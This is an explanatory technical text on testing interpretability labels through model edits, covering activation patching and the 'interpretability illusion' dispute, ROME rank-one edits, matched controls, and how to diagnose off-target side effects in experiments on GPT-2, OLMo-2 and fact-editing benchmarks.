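The table shows how much of the correct name's lead each patch removed and, in brackets, the share of answers that switched to the wrong name. A value above 100% means the wrong name took the lead on average.

| Copied from the other sentence | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
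| Everything | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| Trained direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Its connected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Its disconnected part | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

In the MLP, copying everything slightly helped the correct answer, while copying one direction removed nearly half its lead. Most of that effect disappeared without the disconnected part, as in the two-dimensional example. In the residual stream, all three patches that should have worked did. For that column, "connected" means connected to the three heads that copy names, since every direction in the stream can affect at least one later component. The residual-stream direction was also close to the one those heads are most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78. So patching can find a direction that the model uses, but a patch's success alone doesn't distinguish that case from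 the MLP.

The effect doesn't require a trained MLP. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random ones, they found a direction with a stronger effect than the original direction. They expect such directions in most MLP layers between two communicating components. GPT-2 small's MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to a stream of 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on the layer's output. The disconnected part is available because the neurons pick up most of what is in the stream, and the dormant part is available because the output matrix can write in any direction.

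### The same route in a rank-one weight edit

In the two-dimensional example, a weight edit can reproduce the patch's effect on French text. The original matrix, (0 1), gives the first coordinate zero weight. Adding a rank-one piece that reads along (1, 0) and writes −1 changes the matrix to (−1 1). The output on French text is then (−1)(−1) + 0 = 1, the same as after the patch. But the weight edit applies to every input, so it also changes the output on German text from 0 to −1.

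The edit connects a pattern the matrix used to ignore to an output it didn't ordinarily produce. ROME can do this too, because its read direction depends on the input for the subject and the statistics of typical inputs, but not on the matrix it edits. The original matrix therefore doesn't have to respond to that direction.

Makelov and colleagues proved that every patch along one direction in an MLP has a matching rank-one edit with the same effect at the patched token. Conversely, they approximated real ROME edits in GPT-2 XL by intervening on a single direction, and the approximation was close in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the intervention scored below 0.001 for every edit on the scale Hase and colleagues used. This explains how ROME can succeed at layers that did not store the fact.

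They don't consider it a fault that ROME uses a dormant pathway, since a fact edit is supposed to change the model. But the edit's success doesn't show that the layer held the original fact.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an interpretability illusion. Two months later, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several of the researchers behind the patching method, objected to the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see the effect as an ordinary fact about how networks represent information. Natural inputs vary along many directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine feature direction will often have a disconnected part as well.

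Their main example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues treat the third value as the true carrier of x and the combination of the first two as the illusion. Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the true direction, (0, 0, 1), which left (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output rose only to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the full effect, so the true direction fails the test.

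This figure depends on how the direction is scaled. The patching formula requires a direction of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Rescaling it to length one restores the full effect, contrary to the claim in a footnote of the reply that rescaling would make the result worse.

| Direction | Effect left, not rescaled | Effect left, rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third value (true carrier) | 20% | 100% |
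| First two values combined ("illusion") | 40% | 100% |

Wu and colleagues are still right that the test fails in this network, because it does not distinguish the two directions at either scale. The network has only one output, so the connected part of every direction points the same way. GPT-2 small's MLP has 768 connected dimensions, so the test is much more informative there. Makelov and colleagues themselves noted that the labels in the toy network are artificial, since rotating the hidden values makes the "illusory" direction look like the true one.

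The reply also questions the evidence from real models. The patch changes 4.2% of answers in a model that gets more than 90% right, which looks to Wu and colleagues like a failure to find anything. They add that a patch can halve the correct name's lead without changing any answers, for example by lowering that name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the lead in this task is typically much larger, about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of it would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, because several components normally contribute to the answer.

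The criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions could produce one particular answer without representing anything more general. Makelov, Lange and colleagues partly agree in the conference version of the original paper (2024), where they write that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and that version, which keeps the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues' objection also applies to ROME's search for a new output.

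Experiments cannot settle part of the disagreement. In the two-dimensional example, the activation on French text can be written as (−½, −½) + (−½, ½). One could describe the component as carrying two language signals that cancel in the second coordinate, with the patch changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible but find it unlikely, because similar directions appear in random MLPs and it would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating components contained signals that cancel exactly.

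Under either description, the MLP's ordinary output does not help the model choose the name. A label such as "tells later layers which name is repeated" would therefore be wrong for this MLP, even though patching along one of its directions changes the answer as the label predicts.

### How much freedom the edit has

All three studies found edits that work in unexpected places by letting an optimiser choose part of the edit. A short calculation shows why this is so powerful. Let g be the gradient of the target behaviour with respect to a component's output. A small edit that adds u to the output changes the behaviour by

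g·u = ‖g‖ ‖u‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the edit and the gradient. An optimiser can choose u to point along g, which makes cos θ equal to 1. In a stream with 768 coordinates, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√768, or 0.036. The optimised edit therefore has about the same effect as a random edit 28 times as large.

The calculation requires only that later layers respond to something the component could write, whether or not it normally does. This is true of most components. The optimiser takes the necessary information from its training examples and puts it into the edit, so a successful edit may provide no evidence about what the component contained before.

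The table compares how many numbers the researchers adjusted to produce the target behaviour in some of the edits discussed so far.

| Edit | Adjusted numbers |
| --- | --- |
| Zeroing one labelled singular value | 0 |
| Making one subcomponent predict "o" after emoticons, by hand | 1 (the strength) |
| Adding average differences at 16 heads in Alpaca-7B | 1 (the strength) |
| Trained direction in GPT-2 small's MLP | 3,072 |
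| ROME's new output in GPT-J | 4,096 |
| Trained edit at one head in Alpaca-7B | 4,224 |

An edit with no adjustable numbers rarely produces a specific predicted change by luck. Success is therefore much better evidence for the label if the label determines the edit's component, direction and strength before anyone sees the result. The table's count of adjustable numbers can understate a researcher's freedom, because trying ten strengths or ten labels and reporting the best one also optimises the edit.

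In Alpaca-7B, the simple edits worked better at the chosen heads than at random ones, which Wang and Veitch treat as a by-product of poor edits. But adding a head's own average difference tests whether the model responds to a signal the head already carries, while a trained edit tests whether the head could be made to carry one. The simple edits may therefore have found a real difference between the heads. The experiment can't settle this because it didn't include random heads with equally reliable edit vectors.

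Optimised edits are more useful for refuting a label than for supporting it. A fixed edit can fail because its strength or direction was slightly wrong, even if the label is right. If an optimiser with thousands of adjustable numbers also fails at the labelled component but succeeds at similar ones, that is strong evidence against the claim that the component can control the behaviour.

### Which controls to run

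The most basic control is the same edit at random components that match the labelled one. They should be in the same layer, since the choice of layer explained most of the variation in ROME's success. For singular-value scaling, matching |s − 1|σ makes the edits to the matrix equally large, but their effects also depend on how often inputs overlap with the read direction r. A better quantity to match is the average of

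|s − 1| σ |r·x|

over ordinary inputs x, which measures how much the edit changes the matrix's output in practice. If the labelled component has a larger effect than all 50 matched controls, the probability of this happening by luck is 1/51, or about 2%.

Random components are often a weak control, because researchers tend to label components that already stand out. A second set of controls should contain the strongest components without the label, chosen by their gradients or by the damage from removing them. In the Alpaca experiment, the heads ranked 17th to 32nd by probe accuracy would have been a natural choice, because their edit vectors would have been nearly as reliable as those of the top 16. Using them would have removed the unfairness of the comparison with random heads.

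If an optimiser set any part of the edit, the researcher should also run the same optimiser at other places, with the same training examples, the same number of adjustable parameters and the same search over settings. Wang and Veitch, for instance, used a learning rate 20 times higher for single heads than for all heads together, so a control could fail just because its learning rate was not tuned. Running the optimiser on a copy of the component with random weights shows how much the optimiser can achieve when the component has learned nothing.

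It also helps to retest a rank-one edit after removing the part of its read direction that the original matrix ignored. If the effect disappears, the edit probably created a new connection. This is a reason for doubt but not a refutation, because, as Wu and colleagues' objection implies, a genuine read direction can also have an ignored part. The size of the ignored part is not informative by itself. In GPT-2 small's MLP, a random direction has about 75% of its squared length in the ignored dimensions, while the misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found had only about 42%.

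Suppose a fixed edit to a head labelled "German" makes German continuations 12 percentage points more common, while the same edit at each of 50 matched heads adds no more than 3 points. Suppose also that optimised edits add 30 points at the labelled head and 28 at a typical matched head. The fixed edits support the location claim, but the optimised edits provide little evidence for or against it, because they work almost as well at a typical matched head. If the fixed edit instead added 11 points or more at each of the ten strongest unlabelled heads, the location claim would fail, although the labelled head could still influence German output.

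## Measuring side effects and deciding what they mean

An edit that changes only the labelled component can still have effects the label doesn't predict. Suppose weakening a component labelled "German" makes the model worse at German and, to a lesser degree, at Dutch. This counts against the claim that the component handles only German. The component might handle Germanic languages in general, or it might have a second function that the model also uses for Dutch. It's also possible that the component does handle only German and the edit itself caused the extra harm. A researcher has to determine which explanation is right before correcting the label.

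### Four causes of an off-target effect

| Cause | Pattern of damage | Test that separates it from the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The label is too narrow | Falls on inputs related to the labelled ones | Write a broader label, predict which untested inputs the edit will harm, and check |
| The component has several jobs | Falls on unrelated kinds of input, with little harm to anything between them | Edit only the part of the component that responds to one kind, and see whether the other recovers |
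| The edit is too blunt | Changes with the type or strength of the edit | Make a narrower or weaker edit with the same on-target effect |
| General damage | Falls on nearly everything | Make random edits that change the layer's output by the same amount |

A good first step is to measure how active the component is on the harmed inputs. By the spillover rule, scaling a rank-one piece has no effect on a prompt where no token overlaps with the piece's read direction. So if editing a component harmed French but the component was inactive on French text, that would suggest a mistake in the experiment.

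Distinguishing a label that is too narrow from a component with several functions is harder, because "German or chemistry" is also broader than "German". If the original label was too narrow, the broader one should predict other side effects. "Germanic languages" predicts that the edit will also harm Swedish, which the researcher can test, while "German or chemistry" suggests no third subject to test.

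An edit can change more of the component than the label describes, or change the right part too strongly. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, point out that even simply deleting a component shifts activations away from their usual values.

If random edits of the same size do as much harm as the labelled edit, general damage is the likely cause. If they do much less harm, the rest of the model may depend on the edited component, as with the component in Braun and colleagues' model that seems to set the typical size of later activations.

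### Removing German with a single number

In 2026, a researcher at Goodfire tried to remove German from the small language model that Braun and colleagues had split into subcomponents. Training could change only one number for each chosen subcomponent, a factor that multiplied its output and started at 1. It pushed the model's error on German towards 10.83 nats, which is the error of a model that gives every token the same probability. A penalty discouraged changes to the model's predictions on English. (A nat is a unit of prediction error, and adding 0.10 nats raises perplexity by about 10.5%.)

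The researcher began with the 16 subcomponents that ranked highest for a connection with German. For comparison, they trained rank-one LoRA adapters on all 24 of the model's weight matrices, adjusting about 55,000 numbers. With little German training text, scaling the 16 subcomponents damaged English less than the adapters. With more text, the adapters caught up and then did less damage than the scaling.

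The penalty protected only English because the researcher had forgotten to include other languages. Tests showed that both methods had often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian. The researcher could have anticipated this from the labels, since 13 of the 16 described foreign text in general, one described German together with Swedish and Finnish, and only one described German alone.

The researcher then scaled only the subcomponent labelled "German", which is in the value matrix of the last attention layer. The second column of the table shows how much German text each method needed to bring German to chance level while damaging English by less than 0.10 nats. The other columns come from runs with 2,048 German tokens.

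| Edit | German tokens needed | French and Spanish | Italian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One subcomponent, sign flipped | 4 | Almost untouched | Harmed |
| Adapters on all 24 matrices | 32 | Harmed | Harmed |
| Rank-one adapter on the subcomponent's own matrix | Between 4 and 32 | Harmed | Harmed |

The adapter on the same matrix serves as a control. It did not spare French and Spanish, so the choice of matrix does not explain the selectivity. The single subcomponent probably did better because its read direction was fixed. An adapter learns its read direction, and since its training protected only English, it could use any signal that meant "not English". Rank-four adapters on all the matrices harmed the other languages less than rank-one adapters did, but still substantially.

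Training a single factor that scales the subcomponent ruined the model's German in two ways. In some runs the factor became negative, so the subcomponent subtracted what it used to add. In others the factor became very large. Negative factors did less damage to English, and the researcher suggests that suppressing German is cleaner than amplifying a signal until it disrupts the model.

Both solutions push the subcomponent outside its natural range, so the result doesn't show how much of the model's German normally depended on it. Setting the factor to zero, which deletes the subcomponent, would measure that. The factor passed through zero before becoming negative, so deletion alone was probably not enough to bring German to chance level.

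The edit damaged Italian but not French or Spanish, so it did not damage foreign text in general. The researcher asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to investigate, and it found that the subcomponent was not purely German. A brief look at the activating examples seemed to confirm this. The label "German" was therefore incomplete, and only the off-target test had exposed the problem.

The right replacement label is less obvious. If "European languages" were correct, the edit should also harm Spanish, which is much closer to Italian than German is. The subcomponent may have two functions, or it may respond to some pattern that German and Italian text share. Testing it on other languages, and on Italian text with and without the suspected pattern, would help distinguish these possibilities.

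The comparison between 4 and 32 tokens also makes the single subcomponent look better than it should. The researcher acknowledges that the method is "in a sense" cheating, because finding and labelling the subcomponent had already used a lot of German text, while the adapters started without that help. The experiment also did not include the same one-number edit on subcomponents with other labels, which would show how unusual the result is.

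When an edit changes 16 components, a method from Shah and colleagues can help estimate how much each one contributed to the damage. They delete many random sets of components and fit a regression that gives each component a score for each example. For an image classifier with 2,306 filters, they added up these scores to predict the effect of deleting a new random tenth of the filters. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.75 with the real effect, compared with 0.52 when the scores came from deleting one filter at a time. With French error as the outcome, the same method could show whether the subcomponents labelled "foreign text" caused the harm to French.

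### Deleting "red" and losing "cyan"

Nobody knew the right label in advance in the German experiment, but in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) knew it because they had put the concept in place themselves. They trained small autoencoders to compress a colour into four or five numbers and reconstruct it. During training, they pulled examples labelled "red" towards the positive end of the first number, using labels on fewer than 0.1% of the examples.

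They then removed red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the red direction from the activations while the model runs. Weight ablation permanently zeroes the weights that write or read the first number. The table shows how much each edit increased the reconstruction error.

| Colour | Suppression | Weight ablation | Weight ablation, first number reserved for red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
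| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey and white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Replacing red with a random colour would give an average error of about 0.33, so weight ablation destroyed cyan as thoroughly as red. Cyan is the opposite of red, and it apparently lay at the negative end of the same axis in the model. If red is (1, 0, 0, 0) and cyan is (−1, 0, 0, 0), zeroing the first number removes both.

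The result for suppression is puzzling. Fraser and Wielopolski's formula also removes negative values, so suppression should have harmed cyan too. The reported zero would make sense if the actual edit changed only colours on the red side of the axis, which is also the right edit for testing the label "red".

Whether the problem is the edit or the label depends on what the label describes. If "red" describes only the positive end of the axis, the label is correct and weight ablation is too blunt. If it describes the whole axis, the label is too narrow, and "red versus cyan" would be better. Scaling a rank-one piece always changes both ends, so researchers should label both before making such an edit. The direction for feminine pronouns in GPT-2 similarly writes the opposite of its label on "he" prompts.

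Fraser and Wielopolski solved the problem in another model by also pushing all colours away from the first number during training, leaving only red there. That model also had an extra dimension and extra hidden layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reserving the first number for red. For each design, they chose the model with the most selective edits from 60 training runs, and the selectivity of weight ablation varied considerably between runs.

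### How many jobs a neuron has

Two-ended components are common in current language models. Many of these models use neurons that multiply two readings of the residual stream, one of which can be negative. Such a neuron can therefore add its output weights to the stream on some inputs and subtract them on others. Several researchers now label each sign, or pole, separately.

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures are preliminary and depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job.

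Cammarata argues that a neuron's apparently unrelated functions usually grow out of a single one. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. If this is typical, most side effects of editing one pole come from labels that are too narrow, and much of the damage should fall on related subjects where the neuron is only weakly active.

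But deleting a neuron from the weights removes both poles. Even if each pole had only one function, the deletion could disrupt two unrelated behaviours, just as weight ablation removed both red and cyan. Deleting a whole neuron may therefore not be selective, despite the 90% figure.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result doesn't rule out a neuron that adds one concept on some inputs and an unrelated one on others, which is the case that matters for a permanent edit.

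One of their examples shows how a single job can look like several. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated label describes when the neuron activates and doesn't mention John. A researcher who deleted this neuron and saw that the model did worse on passwords and the Bible might conclude that the neuron had two jobs. The label "promotes John" explains both effects. If it is right, deleting the neuron should also harm other facts about people named John, which the researcher could test.

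In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure how much a label leaves out. They deleted a neuron, then restored activations that a language model had predicted from the neuron's description alone. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% as much damage as the best possible restoration of this kind. The remaining 27% could be due to functions the description omits, or to poor predictions of how active the neuron should be.

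They also found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either one role or one that matters far more than the rest, though some have several. One neuron's main role involves Colorado, but it also has a rare second role involving tornadoes. A random sample of text might not mention tornadoes, so a test on that sample would miss this side effect of deleting the neuron. Off-target tests should therefore include text chosen because the component is active on it, as well as ordinary text.

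A neuron with a single function may still be hard to test by deletion. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Each neuron may therefore contribute less to any one prediction in a large model, which would make both on-target and off-target effects harder to detect.

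### Removing memorised text and losing arithmetic

The same four causes apply to edits that remove many pieces at once. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to delete the parts of a language model that reproduce memorised training text. They identified these parts by their curvature, which measures how sharply the model's average error rises when its weights change in one direction. Directions that many inputs share tend to have high curvature. Directions that matter for only a few inputs have low curvature, because changing the weights along them has little effect on the model's error on other inputs.

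To estimate the curvature for a weight matrix W, Merullo and colleagues recorded the inputs to the matrix and the gradients at its output over about 20 million tokens. They computed two matrices from this data, A for how the input coordinates vary together and G for how the gradients do. Let v_j be the eigenvectors of A, with eigenvalues μ_j, and let u_i be the eigenvectors of G, with eigenvalues λ_i. Then the weight matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces:

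W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

Each piece has a read direction v_j, a write direction u_i, and an estimated curvature of λ_i μ_j. The edit kept the pieces with the highest curvature until they made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the coefficients of all the others to zero. It changed two of the MLP matrices in each of three late layers of OLMo-2 7B.

The edit reduced the model's exact recitation of memorised passages from its training data from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The table shows the edited model's scores on other abilities as a percentage of the unedited model's scores.

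| Task | Score kept |
| --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On one word problem, the edited model wrote the same working as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit also reduced accuracy much more on rare kinds of fact than on common ones. Accuracy on matching chief executives to companies fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed.

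General damage can't explain such an uneven pattern, although the model did get somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text (perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8). The label "memorisation" seems too narrow. The edit selects pieces because few inputs need them, so "narrowly used" describes them better. Arithmetic and rare facts may both depend on such pieces. Merullo and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, but they note that the model may also have memorised the answers to arithmetic problems, in which case "memorisation" would fit. Testing the edited model on sums that are very unlikely to appear in the training data could help to decide between these explanations, provided the original model can solve them.

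The edit might also be too broad. It removes a very large number of pieces, some of which might be used only for recitation and others only for arithmetic. A researcher could test this by restoring the deleted pieces in groups. If restoring one group brought back arithmetic but not recitation, a narrower edit would be possible.

The percentages in the table can be misleading because a model can get points by guessing. If accuracy on a true-or-false task falls from 60% to 57%, the model keeps 95% of its score but only 70% of its advantage over guessing. This can make logical tasks with few possible answers look more robust than they are, so side effects should be reported alongside the score expected from guessing.

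### What fact-editing benchmarks miss

Researchers who edit facts in models have developed standard tests for side effects. *SCAN* (2026) lists four common measures: whether the edit works on the original prompt, whether it works on rewordings, whether answers to out-of-scope questions stay the same (called locality or specificity), and whether the model keeps its general ability.

CounterFact tests for damage to neighbouring facts by asking about subjects similar to the edited one. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes this as a harder test than the out-of-scope questions in ZsRE, another common benchmark. The score also depends on which facts are counted. *SUIT* (2025) uses only the CounterFact facts that the model got right before the edit, since an edit can't damage an answer that was already wrong. If a model got 50 of 100 neighbouring facts right before an edit and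 10 of those wrong afterwards, its accuracy fell by 10 points, but it lost 20% of its correct answers.

Some changes beyond the edited fact are desirable because they follow logically from it. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of changing who the musician Prince's sibling is. The model should then also change its answer about the profession of Prince's sibling, but not about Prince's mother. The RippleEdits benchmark tests both kinds of question. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) found that typical editing methods made 62.5% of the desired changes on average, but disturbed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. The 64.7% is a share of all the facts that should have stayed the same, so if the model did not know some of them before the edit, it lost a larger share of those it knew.

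The same distinction applies to labels. If a component is labelled "identifies the country a text is about", changes in which language and currency the model mentions are both on-target effects. The researcher should list such effects before making the edit, so that nobody can interpret them afterwards to fit a preferred conclusion.

Broad exams of general ability are too insensitive to be the only test for side effects. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) tested edited versions of Llama 3 8B on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Even the worst method, ROME, lowered accuracy by only 1.17%. Questions close to the edited facts showed much clearer differences between methods. An edit can cause serious local damage while barely changing the score on a broad exam, because few of the exam's questions depend on the damaged part.

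Even testing neighbouring facts can miss damage further away. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built a network of 432,562 facts, linking two facts if they share an entity such as a person or place. They used LoRA adapters to teach four language models false facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. They then repeated questions about facts one to five links away from the altered ones, using only questions the models had answered correctly before.

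Errors appeared at every distance from the edited fact. Across about 139,000 pairs of an edited fact and another fact, roughly 36% of the previously correct answers became wrong. Facts that share their answer with many other facts were the most vulnerable. Confusion between similar names explained few of the errors. The error rate was 64% when the names were almost identical, but such pairs made up less than 1% of the total, and the rate was still 35% when the names had almost nothing in common.

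Zhang and colleagues also tested each model on 50 unrelated questions to separate these errors from general damage. Fifty questions are enough to detect a collapse but not a small decline. The training included 400 facts from distant parts of the network and 100 questions on other subjects, partly to protect unrelated behaviour. Good results on unrelated questions may therefore show only that this protection worked, much as the penalty in the German experiment protected performance in English while performance in French declined.

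Most tests of edited facts also lack questions to which the new answer would be wrong. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited models completed both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods they tested failed on such negated prompts, on all four datasets. The methods also all did much worse when the question was whether the new fact was true or false.

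Liu and colleagues suspect that the edits link the name directly to the word "English", largely regardless of the words between them. Such an edit would be too broad, because it would change the model's response to the name in every kind of sentence. To support that conclusion, the researcher should also check how often the unedited model answers "French" to the negated prompt. If it usually does, part of the failure comes from a weakness with negation that predates the edit.

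### Comparing edits at the same on-target effect

A weak edit usually does little damage, so a low off-target score means little without the on-target score. The editing method introduced in *ALOE* (2026) left 98–100% of out-of-scope answers unchanged in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, while ROME left at most 20% unchanged on Qwen3-8B. But the new method gave the edited answer to only 22–47% of reworded questions, less than the best competing results on each model. It may preserve more out-of-scope answers partly because its edits apply to fewer phrasings.

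A fair comparison of the damage from different edits requires that they have the same on-target effect. For example, if two edits make a model continue ambiguous prompts in German less often, their side effects should be compared when both reduce German continuations by the same amount.

| Edit | Fall in German continuations | Increase in French error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 points | 0.010 nats |
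| B at full strength | 30 points | 0.045 nats |
| B at one-third strength | 10 points | 0.005 nats |

Edit B does more damage than edit A at full strength, even per point of on-target effect, but half as much when their on-target effects are equal. Dividing damage by on-target effect doesn't make edits with different on-target effects comparable, because the two quantities need not grow at the same rate. In this example, the on-target effect grows in proportion to the strength of the edit, while the damage grows with its square, as one would expect for small edits if the model's French error starts near a minimum.

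Researchers should therefore run each edit at several strengths, plot damage against on-target effect, and compare the curves at a level chosen beforehand. If the curves cross, neither edit is better overall. The on-target measure should include rewordings and unseen examples, or a narrow edit will look just as effective as a broad one. It should also distinguish stronger edits from weaker ones. In the German experiment, the main target was chance-level error, and two edits that both reach this ceiling may differ in how much they changed the model.

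Researchers can also compare the on-target effects of edits that do equal damage. Merullo and colleagues did this approximately, by comparing edits that left the model with similar perplexity on ordinary text.

| Edit to OLMo-2 7B | Perplexity | Training passages still recited exactly | Quotations still recited exactly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Deleting low-curvature pieces | 22.8 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
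| Deleting small singular values | 22.5 | 3.0% | 17.5% |
| Trained mask over individual weights | 23.6 | 6.0% | 60.0% |

The trained mask, which learned from examples of memorised text, did much worse on quotations than on training passages. Deleting small singular values worked almost as well as deleting low-curvature pieces, so these results alone are weak evidence that low curvature marks the weights used for recitation. Perplexity is also a single average, so two edits with the same perplexity could harm very different abilities. For example, one might ruin arithmetic and the other French.

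Random control edits are an exception, and should still match the labelled edit in how much they change the layer's output. Matching their on-target effect instead would often require random edits so large that they would break the model, and almost any labelled edit would look selective by comparison.
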